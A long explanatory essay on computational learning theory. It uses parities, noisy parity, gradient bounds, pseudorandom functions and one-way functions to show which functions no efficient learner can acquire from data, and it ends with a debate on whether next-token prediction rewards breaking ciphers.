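# What learning-hardness theorems imply about the capabilities AI can gain from training data

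## What does it mean for a function to be hard to learn?

Computational learning theory is the part of computer science that studies which functions an algorithm can learn from examples, and how much data and computing time this takes. Its learning-hardness theorems prove that no efficient algorithm can learn a given family of functions from a given kind of data. These proofs usually depend on a cryptographic assumption. The functions are often small and quick to compute, and a modest neural network could compute them if someone set its weights by hand. Developers build today's AI models largely by training them on examples, so these theorems might imply limits on what such models can learn to do.

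The field took shape when Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He counted a skill as learned if a machine acquired it without being explicitly programmed, and he asked which skills a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. He thought most ordinary teaching combines learning and programming.

### Learning from labelled examples

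In the basic setting, an unknown function, called the target, assigns each input a label, 0 or 1. The learner receives some inputs with their labels and must produce a rule, called a hypothesis, that predicts the labels of new inputs. For a spam filter, for example, the inputs are emails, and the labels come from people who have marked some of them as junk.

The learner does not know the target function, but it knows the concept class, the family of functions from which the target comes. A target distribution determines how often each input appears when the hypothesis is tested. In Valiant's setting, the training inputs come from the same distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input drawn from the target distribution.

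For example, each input might be a string of 50 random bits. Somebody has secretly chosen 25 of the positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of them hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. This kind of function is called a parity. The concept class contains one function for every way of choosing 25 positions out of 50, about 1.26 × 10^14 functions.

Valiant's standard for learning a function is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern form. Given a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. "Probably" allows for an unlucky batch of examples, and "approximately" allows for rare inputs that never appeared in training. The full definition requires this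 for every target function in the class and every distribution over inputs. An efficient learner does this in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The hypothesis may take any form, and need not be a parity, but it must be quick to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could simply store the examples and put off all the computation until it had to make a prediction.

Some classes of functions are easy to learn. One consists of rules of the form "label 1 exactly when bit 3 is on, bit 8 is off and bit 20 is on", where the learner doesn't know which bits are relevant. The learner starts with a list of every possible condition and, for each example labelled 1, strikes out the conditions that the example violates. After enough examples, the remaining conditions form a rule close to the target. The learner makes a little visible progress from each example, which it will not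 do with parities.

### Representation, information and computation

"Can a network learn this function?" runs together three questions, and the answers can differ.

One question, about representation, is whether some setting of the network's weights computes the function. For parities, such a setting exists. The network can add up the bits in the secret positions and pass the total through a zigzag function that is low at even numbers and high at odd ones. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) used a network with one hidden layer and ten hidden units per input bit, which is more than enough to express every parity on its inputs. For 50 bits, the network has 500 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards.

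Another question is whether the examples contain enough information to identify the target. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 50 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 1.26 × 10^14 divided by 2^50, or about 0.11. Fifty clean examples are therefore usually enough to identify the target, and sixty almost always are.

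This is typical. For any finite set H of candidate hypotheses that includes the target, Servedio gives a general guarantee: a hypothesis that fits

m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

random examples has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Put in 1.26 × 10^14 candidates, 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, and m comes to about 3,700. (Parities need far fewer because a wrong parity is so badly wrong.) The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. Even the class of all circuits of polynomial size, which covers more or less anything one could hope to compute quickly, needs only a polynomial number of examples. Data is rarely the obstacle, then.

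Even if the examples determine the target, finding it takes computation. A brute-force search tests every possible choice of 25 positions against the data. At a billion choices per second, this takes about 35 hours, which is slow but feasible.

A much better method is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. Let s₁ to s₅₀ represent the secret, with sᵢ equal to 1 if position i belongs to the chosen subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation in which the sᵢ for the positions where the input has a 1 add up to the label, counting any odd total as 1 and any even total as 0. With three bits, suppose input 110 has label 1, input 011 has label 0 and input 111 has label 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives s₃ = 1 (in odd-even arithmetic, −1 and 1 are the same). Then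 s₂ must be 1 and s₁ must be 0, so the secret subset is positions 2 and 3. With 50 unknowns, this method takes roughly 50³ = 125,000 elementary steps, which a computer completes in a fraction of a second.

### What "polynomial time" measures

The gap between 35 hours and an instant is striking, but theorists care more about what happens as the problem grows.

| Input bits (n) | Subsets of half the bits | Time to test them all, at a billion per second | Elimination steps (about n³) |
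|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 35 hours | 125,000 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 3 trillion years | 1,000,000 |
| 200 | 9.1 × 10^58 | 3 × 10^42 years | 8,000,000 |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Elimination runs in polynomial time because doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight, but exhaustive search does not, because doubling n roughly squares the number of steps.

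Running time is measured against the length of the input, which people often get wrong when the input is a number. Kanade (2017) stresses in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning* that for problems about a large number N, polynomial means polynomial in the number of bits needed to write N, not in N itself. Counting up to a 600-digit number takes around 10^600 steps, although the number fits in a short paragraph.

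"Polynomial" describes how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, not how long it takes at any particular size. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless in practice, and a problem with no polynomial-time algorithm may still be easy at the sizes people need. A theorem that rules out polynomial-time learners therefore does not, by itself, establish the input size, in bits, at which learning becomes impractical.

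### Noise

If each label is flipped at random with probability 10%, the true subset still agrees with about 90% of the labels, while a wrong one agrees with about 50%. A couple of hundred examples therefore still contain more than enough information to tell them apart.

Elimination, however, no longer works, because it adds equations together and each addition makes the result less reliable. Recovering one secret bit from 50 random equations means combining about 25 of them, and if each label is right 90% of the time, the sum of 25 labels is right only 50.2% of the time.

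At 50 bits, a crude method works. The learner picks 50 examples at random, solves their equations as if no label were flipped, checks the answer against the remaining data, and tries again with a new batch if it fails. All 50 labels are clean about once in 200 attempts. Even allowing for batches whose equations do not have a unique solution, the method needs fewer than a thousand attempts on average, which is a trivial amount of computation. At 500 bits, the chance of a clean batch is about 1 in 10^23, so the method is infeasible.

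Experts believe noisy parity is hard to learn, although small instances are easy. The best general algorithm Servedio reports for any constant noise rate below one half takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible. Experts think the problem is hard because decades of attempts to find such an algorithm have failed, and because it is closely related to decoding random error-correcting codes, for which decades of work have not produced an efficient algorithm either.

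### Hard for gradient descent, or hard for everyone?

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, not Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would change the network's average error on a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This works well when a partly correct guess has a lower error than an entirely wrong one. But with parities, a guess with 24 of the 25 positions right and one wrong agrees with the true labels on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with every position wrong.

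Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this observation into a bound. They asked how much the gradient, at a given setting of the weights, depends on which function is the secret one. If the gradient is nearly the same whatever the secret, following it cannot lead there. For a class H of functions that are uncorrelated with one another, as different parities are on random inputs, they proved that the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most

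G² / |H|,

where G measures how sensitively the network's output responds to its weights. For the class of all parities on d bits, this is G²/2^d. For the 25-out-of-50 case the variance is at most G² divided by 1.26 × 10^14, and taking the square root, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no bigger than one eleven-millionth of G. Averaging over m random examples leaves sampling noise of about G/√m. To see the signal through that noise, one would need something like 10^14 examples, which is no improvement on trying all the subsets.

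The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not avoid it. In the same paper's experiments, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs reached about 30 bits. The bound depends heavily on how many secret positions the parity uses. A parity on 3 bits out of 50 has only 19,600 candidates, and its signal is correspondingly easier to find.

An earlier theorem by Michael Kearns gives a similar result for a broader family of methods, called statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses properties of the examples and receives the average of each over the whole distribution, to within a set tolerance, but has no access to individual examples. Kearns proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no efficient algorithm of this kind learns parities. Since a gradient is an average, the theorem covers gradient descent on the full distribution.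 Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the result carries over to training on small batches only with limits on batch size and on the precision of the gradients.

The hardness theorems depend on those limits. Abbe and Sandon (2020) note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. A precise enough gradient on a single example can reveal that example's label, and Gaussian elimination can then recover the parity from enough labeled examples. The theorems rule out learning from imprecise averages over many examples.

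Statistical query bounds show that every algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether any particular parity is hard. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) partly answers this question. It proves that for any fixed parity above a minimal size, including the one that uses all the input bits, gradient descent with small random perturbations fails to train a network with one hidden layer to do anything meaningful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, does learn the all-bits parity. Designers can choose a suitable network if they know the target in advance, but they have no basis for choosing one when the parity depends on a random secret subset of the bits.

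A function can be hard to learn even when training has no traps, meaning bad solutions that every small change makes worse. Furman and colleagues studied a simplified relative of neural networks that can also express parities, and proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, it has no such traps. But around a half-learned parity they found a region that gets exponentially flatter as the number of bits increases. Some small changes would still improve the solution there, but the slope that training follows to find them is almost zero.

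A function can be hard to learn in at least two senses. It may be hard for a particular method, or hard for every known method. Clean parity is hard for gradient descent but easy for Gaussian elimination, so anyone who recognises the problem can switch methods. For noisy parity, no efficient method is known. A claim that AI "cannot learn" a function is therefore much stronger when it rests on the second kind of hardness.

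### Functions built to be unlearnable

The strongest hardness results use functions from cryptography, where people have tried for half a century to design functions that nobody can work out from examples.

The basic object is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. Kanade uses cubing with remainders, which is closely related to the RSA cryptosystem. Multiplying two primes, say 5 and 11, gives N = 55. To encrypt 7, we cube it to get 343 and keep the remainder after division by 55, which is 13. Getting from 13 back to 7 means finding a cube root among remainders. With N = 55 anyone can do this by trial, but when the primes have hundreds of digits, no known efficient method works without extra information. Someone who knows the two primes can calculate a private exponent, here 27. Raising 13 to the 27th power and again keeping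 the remainder gives back 7. The private exponent is a key, meaning a short secret that makes the function easy to invert.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. One classic design repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder modulo N, and outputs 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 77 and seed 3, the remainders are 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and the output begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. This output repeats every four bits, so it is easy to distinguish from random bits. When N is thousands of bits long, doing so is thought to be as infeasible as factoring N.

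A short secret key selects a pseudorandom function from a large family, and no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the function's answers from random ones, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. For example, a car could send its key fob a fresh number and unlock only if the fob returns the function's answer for that number. A thief who had recorded thousands of these exchanges would be no better able to answer the next one. The family contains only a small fraction of all possible functions: with 3-bit keys and 3-bit inputs, it has at most 8 of the 256 functions that assign a 0 or 1 to each input. At realistic key lengths the fraction is far smaller, yet no efficient algorithm without the key can tell a function drawn from the family from one drawn at random from all possible functions. Valiant remarked in 1984 that good ciphers would imply that some functions are easy to compute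 but impossible to learn.

The secret subset in the parity example is a kind of key, about 47 bits long. If the examples have no noise, Gaussian elimination can recover this key from them. By contrast, no efficient method can recover the key of a pseudorandom function from examples.

Whether such functions exist depends on whether one-way functions exist, because cryptographers can build both pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. Kanade calls the assumption that one-way functions exist much weaker than the assumption about cube roots. If somebody found a fast way to take those roots, RSA would be in doubt but other cryptosystems could survive, whereas hardly any cryptography would be left without one-way functions.

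This is still an assumption, and Servedio explains why some assumption is unavoidable. If P = NP, computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They could then quickly find a circuit that fits any given set of examples, and every reasonable concept class would be efficiently learnable. Any proof that learning is hard for all efficient algorithms must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP.

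Whether P equals NP remains open, though work on related problems is moving fast. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers have regarded as a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s. Days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that encryption is at risk if AI solves P versus NP, which is true of only one of the two possible answers. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break most encryption and most learning-hardness theorems, while a proof that P ≠ NP would threaten neither. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish them, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert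 on typical instances.

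## What do the theorems forbid, and what do they leave open?

The proof of the basic hardness theorem turns any successful learner into a test that tells a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. By definition, no efficient test can do that, so no efficient learner can exist.

### From a learner to a test

Suppose a secret 128-bit key selects a pseudorandom function from a family of functions that map each 128-bit input to 0 or 1. Suppose also that an efficient learner, after training on m random examples of this function, correctly predicts its output on a fresh random input with probability 1/2 + ε. The learner could be a neural network, a decision tree or a method nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't have to recover the key.

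The owner now receives a sealed box containing either the pseudorandom function, under a key the owner does not know, or a truly random function, whose output on each of the 2^128 possible inputs is an independent coin flip. The owner can find out which function the box contains.

1. Draw m random inputs, get the box's answers, and train the learner on these examples.
2. Draw one more random input and record the learner's prediction for it.
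3. Get the box's answer to that input. If the prediction was right, guess "pseudorandom". If it was wrong, guess "random".

With the pseudorandom function in the box, the prediction is right with probability 1/2 + ε, because that is what the learner can do. With the random function in the box, the answer to the last input is a coin flip unrelated to the training examples, and no learner predicts it better than half the time. The only exception is a last input that already appeared in training. For k-bit inputs the chance of that is at most m/2^k. The owner therefore guesses "pseudorandom" more often when that is the truth, by a margin of at least

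ε − m/2^k.

*Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey by Bogdanov and Rosen, gives this proof in a few lines. With 128-bit inputs and 2^40 examples (about 1.1 trillion, or 18 terabytes of data), the correction m/2^k is at most 2^−88, roughly 3 in 10^27. Memorising the training set is therefore almost useless, and practically all of the learner's advantage carries over to the test.

Even a tiny advantage over guessing is enough to distinguish the function from a random one, because the owner can train the learner once and then check it on 40,000 fresh inputs instead of one. On a random function, the learner would score 50%, give or take a quarter of a percentage point, so 51% accuracy would stand out clearly. The theorem therefore rules out slightly useful predictions as well as good ones.

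Machine-learning engineers run this procedure every day when they train a model on some data and score it on data it has not seen. The proof does not depend on how the learner works. The gradient bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied to one way of training, whereas this result applies to every efficient way, even if the learner picks its own training inputs. As with parities, the examples contain enough information, since about 150 of them almost certainly rule out every key but the right one. As Bogdanov and Rosen point out, every learning algorithm is a potential attack on every pseudorandom function. Anyone who believes that an algorithm learns some class of functions should try it on the candidate ciphers in that class.

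### How simple can a hard function be?

These results apply only if pseudorandom functions exist. Alan Turing believed he had something like one. He described a small program on a Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and, given any sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers, but he didn't prove that no one could.

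Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) gave a construction with a proof in *How to Construct Random Functions*. It uses a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed, say from 128 bits to 256. The function starts with the key as its current string and reads the input bit by bit. At each bit, it runs the generator on the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The input 010 therefore means left, right, left. The function outputs the final string, or just its first bit if only one bit is needed.

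The possible paths form a tree. For 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, too many to write down, but anyone with the key can reach any leaf in 128 steps. The proof works down the tree from the top. If the generator is good, no efficient test can tell the two strings below the key from two independent random strings. Each can then serve as a random seed, so the four strings in the next row also pass for random, and so on. Each replacement of real strings with random ones adds a small error, but the total error stays small because an efficient tester can look at only a limited number of leaves. Any one-way function yields such a generator, and therefore also yields functions that nobody can efficiently learn.

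Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), restate the result for learning. If one-way functions exist, then for some polynomial p(n), no efficient algorithm learns the class of circuits (networks of simple logic gates) with n inputs and at most p(n) gates. This holds for any form of hypothesis that is quick to evaluate.

That last point matters because many other hardness results fail when the learner changes the form of its answer. Consider rules such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". Finding a rule of exactly this shape that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. But the same rule can also be written

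(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d),

and a learner that may answer in this second form learns the class efficiently. Neural networks don't have to express what they learn in any prescribed logical form, so hardness that depends on the form says little about them.

General circuits are about the richest class one could hope to learn, so it is not very surprising that some of them are too hard. Kearns and Valiant proved hardness for much weaker classes, including Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines that have a fixed number of internal states and read a string one symbol at a time) and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1, so a threshold circuit is a simplified neural network.

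They moved most of the work into the input. In the earlier RSA example, encrypting 7 with N = 55 gave 13, and the private exponent 27 recovered the 7. Computing 13^27 takes many steps in sequence, so the input lists 13 and its repeated squares, each reduced to its remainder after division by 55: 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Anyone can compute this list, so including it reveals nothing new. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, someone who knows the private exponent only has to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth entries. The product 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 is 58,032, which leaves remainder 7 after division by 55. A shallow circuit can do this multiplication, with the private exponent built in as the choice of which entries to multiply.

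The label in the learning problem is 1 if the hidden message is odd and 0 if it is even. Cryptographers had already shown that predicting this bit even slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. A learner that beat chance by a small but noticeable margin would therefore break RSA.

A single threshold gate is efficiently learnable from random examples, so no pseudorandom function can be that simple. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a candidate that is only slightly more complex, which Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed. The function takes the majority vote of the bits in one secret set of input positions, then flips the result if a second secret set holds an odd number of 1s. With 1,024 input bits, each set has 10 positions, so only 20 bits affect the answer. Even so, the best known algorithms for learning such functions from random examples take more than polynomial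 time.

### Secret keys, families and growing sizes

The theorems come with conditions, and they are easy to lose when someone shortens the result to "neural networks can't learn cryptography".

The theorems apply only when the key is random and the learner doesn't have it. If the key leaks into the training data, the learner can compute the function as easily as the key's owner can. If the key comes from a list of a million common passwords, a learner can try them all. Because the guarantee averages over keys, a learner may also succeed on a few keys without contradicting the theorems.

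These theorems also apply only to families of target functions, not to one fixed function, because for any fixed function a trivial "learner" can ignore the data and output that function. Writing this learner down requires knowing the function, but many people know published fixed functions such as sorting, multiplication and standard checksums. A particular training method may still fail on such functions, as gradient descent fails on some fixed parities, but that doesn't mean every method must fail.

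The theorems concern families of functions whose size grows without limit, but real ciphers come in one or a few sizes. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key. At a billion keys per second, one machine could try every key in about 2.3 years. Mitsuru Matsui found a faster attack that exploits slight statistical regularities in about 2^43 examples, nearly 9 trillion. This keyed function can therefore be learned from data, given a great deal of it.

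The distinguisher proof still works at a fixed size, with actual numbers in place of "efficient". A learner that uses 2^60 operations and predicts a cipher with 51% accuracy is an attack that needs about 2^60 operations. Cryptographers describe a cipher by its security level, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs. If a cipher really offers 128-bit security, no learner feasible today can predict it. The evidence that a cipher is this secure is a record of failed attacks by skilled people, because no theorem establishes the security level of any cipher in common use.

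### Which inputs?

A PAC learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs, so one hard distribution is enough to prove a class unlearnable. The hardness of Kearns and Valiant's RSA problem depends on such a distribution, which contains only valid lists of repeated squares. Every other string has label 0. Almost no uniformly random string is a valid list, so always answering 0 is almost perfect on uniformly random inputs. Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs, which are the inputs used in the distinguisher proof.

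Hardness might disappear if the inputs had to come from a realistic source. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, studied a version of the theory in which an efficient procedure must be able to generate the inputs. They argue that the usual definition is too demanding because it includes cases where nobody could feasibly draw even one input, let alone collect a dataset.

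They proved that the change can make a very large difference. Their central idea is an "evasive" set, a huge set of inputs from which an efficient procedure can produce little beyond a limited stock of memorised members. The class to be learned contains every function that labels the members of such a set arbitrarily and labels everything else 0. Under the usual definition, learning this class takes exponentially many examples, because one member's label gives no information about another's. But when the source of data is efficient, almost all the members it produces come from the same limited stock. The learner can therefore memorise the labels it sees, answer 0 to everything else, and do well in polynomial time.

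The functions in that example are too complicated for any small circuit to compute. To get a version that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues replaced the arbitrary labels with a pseudorandom function. They had to assume that one-way functions exist and that some evasive sets have members that are easy to recognise. The second assumption is a new conjecture and would imply P ≠ NP. They also found that, for some classes, allowing a slightly larger procedure for generating the inputs raises the number of examples needed from polynomial to exponential.

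Restricting the inputs removes the hardness that comes from data nobody could collect but leaves the cryptographic hardness, so it should reassure a forecaster less than it might seem to. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn because uniformly random inputs are easy to generate. The RSA problem also remains hard because anyone can encrypt random messages.

### The unproved assumption

All of the cryptographic results assume that one-way functions exist, which requires P ≠ NP, and that is still unproved. On 24 November 2026, Aaronson was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP.

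That proof concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. For larger tables, each product contains one entry from every row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds some and subtracts the others. The determinant is quick to compute at any size. The new theorem is that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

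This theorem doesn't give us one-way functions because it restricts the computer too much. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains, a circuit of this kind must produce the right formula for all numbers using only addition and multiplication, while an ordinary computer can manipulate individual bits in any way. Someone attacking a cipher has an ordinary computer, so the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient attack. The bound is also modest. Anthropic's version shows that the circuit size must grow at least like exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Ignoring constants and using powers of 2, that is about 3 million for a table with 1,024 rows, or about three times the number of entries in the table. P versus NP itself still needs new mathematical methods, according to a comment by Varun Kanade, whose lecture notes supplied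 the RSA example, reported in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

*Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) uses five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995 to show why even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough. In one of them, hard problems are everywhere but one-way functions do not exist, because nobody can produce a hard problem together with its solution. Cryptography needs such pairs, because whoever encrypts a message starts with the answer and makes a puzzle out of it. The permanent illustrates the difficulty, since nobody knows a quick way to generate a typical table of numbers together with its permanent.

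Since P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption, theorists have long wanted to derive hardness of learning directly from it. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that standard kinds of proof cannot do this without overturning a widely held belief in complexity theory. Blanc, Koch and colleagues avoided this obstacle in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) by limiting the number of examples.

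Each function in their class hides one logic puzzle, a list of constraints on n yes-or-no variables. If an input contains the puzzle and a position number, its label is the bit at that position in an encoded solution. All other inputs have label 0. One informative example therefore reveals the puzzle but hardly any of the solution. A learner with only about log n examples still has to solve the puzzle, which takes more than polynomial time if these puzzles have no efficient randomised algorithm (a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP). With a number of examples proportional to n, the learner can quickly read the solution off the labels, using the encoding to fill in missing bits.

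So more data can overcome this hardness, and AI developers are good at getting data. A pseudorandom function, by contrast, stays hard to learn however many examples the learner can process. The paper's sharpest example showed that learning takes exponential time even for learners with a fixed fraction of the n examples, but it assumed a form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that no longer holds.

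An earlier assumption of this kind also failed. It was one of the assumptions behind a 2014 hardness result for very simple formulae, and it turned out to be false a year later. Kanade cites this case when he observes that stronger assumptions generally give stronger hardness results, but that obscure assumptions may have had little testing. When a theorem says that a strikingly simple class is hard to learn, readers should first look at what it assumes.

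### Four tasks with one cipher

"Learning a cipher" can mean several different tasks, and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) can illustrate four of them. AES scrambles 128-bit blocks under a key that is usually 128 or 256 bits long, and Bogdanov and Rosen report no significant known weakness in it.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a published function | A key and a block | The encrypted block |
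| Predict a keyed function | Many blocks with their encryptions under one hidden key | The encryption of a new block |
| Predict a generator's output | The encryptions of 1, 2, 3 and so on, under a hidden key | The next encryption in the sequence |
| Invert a one-way function | The encryption of the all-zero block under an unknown key | A key that gives this result |

No hardness theorem prevents a model from computing AES when the key is part of the input, and doing so would not weaken the cipher. With the key supplied, AES is a fixed, public function, and the standard describes every step. A model might struggle to infer those steps from input-output examples alone, but it could also be given the standard.

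Predicting AES under a hidden key is the task in the distinguisher proof. Unlike a random function, AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same result under the same key. The model could therefore rule out every result it has already seen, but 2^40 examples would eliminate only a negligible fraction of the 2^128 possible results. If AES is as strong as cryptographers believe, the model will do no better than guessing.

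With a pseudorandom generator, each new sequence has its own hidden key. Even if a developer trains a model on billions of sequences from other keys and then shows it the beginning of a new one, no efficient model can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody can predict coin flips, so a model that could do this would distinguish the sequence from coin flips, and by definition there is no efficient way to do that for a pseudorandom generator. This result applies only to generators that are pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense, and many of the random-number routines in ordinary software were never meant to be.

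Training data cannot help with inversion, because a developer can have an unlimited amount of it. The same unlimited supply makes inversion look like the most promising task for machine learning.

### Training data that anyone can make

To train a model to invert the function in the last row of the table, a developer picks a random key, encrypts the all-zero block with it, and records the result as the question and the key as the answer. Each example takes a fraction of a microsecond to make. The developer makes a trillion of them, trains the largest model the budget allows, and gives the model the encryption of the all-zero block under a new key.

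The entire project, including making the examples, training on them and running the trained model, can be treated as one algorithm. Its input is the encrypted block at the end, and nobody gives it any secret. If the model finds a working key with noticeable probability, this algorithm inverts the function, and its running time is the project's total computation. So if the function is one-way, either the model fails or the project requires an infeasible amount of computation.

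Kanade makes the same point about cube roots in modular arithmetic. Examples cannot help, because anyone can make them by choosing a number, cubing it and listing the cube first. In Kearns and Valiant's version, an eavesdropper can use the public encryption program to make as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she wants. If she could learn to decrypt from those pairs, the cipher would not be secure.

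Scaling up therefore does not get around the hardness assumption. Bigger models, more examples and longer training all add computation, and the assumption applies however that computation is used. A project that uses 2^90 operations can be treated as an attack of that size. Against a function with 128-bit security, it falls short by a factor of 2^38, about 275 billion, unless training amounts to a better attack than any now known.

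A task can still be learnable when the developer can generate all the training data. Such data contain nothing the developer could not have computed, so success depends on whether the computation is feasible. It evidently is for strong chess, since chess programs become very good by learning from games against their own copies. The conclusion about one-way functions rests entirely on the assumption that the computation they require is infeasible.

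A large language model also trains on material its developer could not easily have produced, such as fifty years of published research on breaking ciphers, but this gives it limited help against a random secret key. The definition that Bogdanov and Rosen use limits the size of the attacker's circuit but not the effort that went into designing it. The circuit can therefore include anything that existed before the key was drawn, such as the weights of a trained model. If a family of functions is pseudorandom in this sense, even a model trained on the whole literature cannot predict it, as long as the model fits within the size limit.

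Data that depend on the secret, such as a leaked key, a log of a faulty device, or a measurement of how long each encryption took, can make the task easy. An attacker cannot generate any of these alone. A model might also discover a flaw in a widely trusted cipher. That would not contradict any theorem, because the cipher would never have been pseudorandom.

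## Does training on text push a model to break ciphers?

Large language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits: 1 bit if p was 1/2, 4 bits if p was 1/16, and 0 if p was 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens.

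Some text contains puzzles followed by their solutions. If a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, a model can predict the whole page well only by factoring. Ordinary training on text therefore seems to reward code-breaking.

### Predictors and imitators

In 2023 AI safety researchers debated whether this refutes the common belief that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. The list of primes is a counterexample, and so is a list of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and, for a good function, infeasible to reverse. Anyone who starts with the passwords can write a page of fingerprints, each followed by the password that produced it, but predicting the page in order requires reversing the hash function to get each password from its fingerprint.

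So predicting text can take more ability than writing it, even when the text isn't encrypted. A model has to predict a scientific paper's results from the methods section, whereas the researchers learned them by running the experiment. It also has to predict typos, which are easier to make than to predict. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

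Critics replied that what a loss function rewards is very weak evidence of what training will find. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but the size of the jackpot is no evidence that they can. A system with limited computation has to use that computation where it most reduces the loss. Another critic imagined rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Winning every game would require breaking RSA, but you can win a third of them by guessing.

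Some arithmetic shows how weak the incentive is. Suppose each password in the list of hashes is ten random lower-case letters. There are about 1.4 × 10^14 possibilities, so a model that ignores the fingerprint has a loss of about 47 bits per password. A model that somehow tested 140 million candidates before answering would find the right one about once in a million lines. That would reduce its average loss by 47 millionths of a bit, and the same computation would surely reduce the loss far more on ordinary prose. Betting on an untested guess is worse. A model that put 99% of its probability on one candidate would add about 6.6 bits to its loss on nearly every line. The better policy is to predict base rates, which here means treating every letter as equally likely. (Real people choose passwords like "password", and a model can simply memorise the fingerprints of the popular ones.)

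The original argument is right that human ability sets no ceiling on the task, since a better predictor than any human would have a lower loss, but the critics are right that this doesn't tell us where training ends up. Defenders of the argument answered that only the direction matters, and that training pushes a human-level model further if becoming more capable would still reduce its loss. That is plausible for predicting the outcomes of news stories or chess games, where a slightly better understanding gives slightly better predictions. It fails for a secure hash function because, as with parities, a half-right idea of how to reverse the function predicts no better than none, so training has no gradient to follow. Tasks like this are therefore poor examples of what training will produce, even though they show most clearly that human ability is not a ceiling.

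Another question in that debate is whether a model reasons well because it imitates people's reasoning or because reasoning helps it predict what they write. One test is to ask a model to predict how a news story will end, and separately to predict what a careful person would write while working out the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, at least part of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. This has to be measured, because the loss function alone does not settle it.

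### The same facts in a different order

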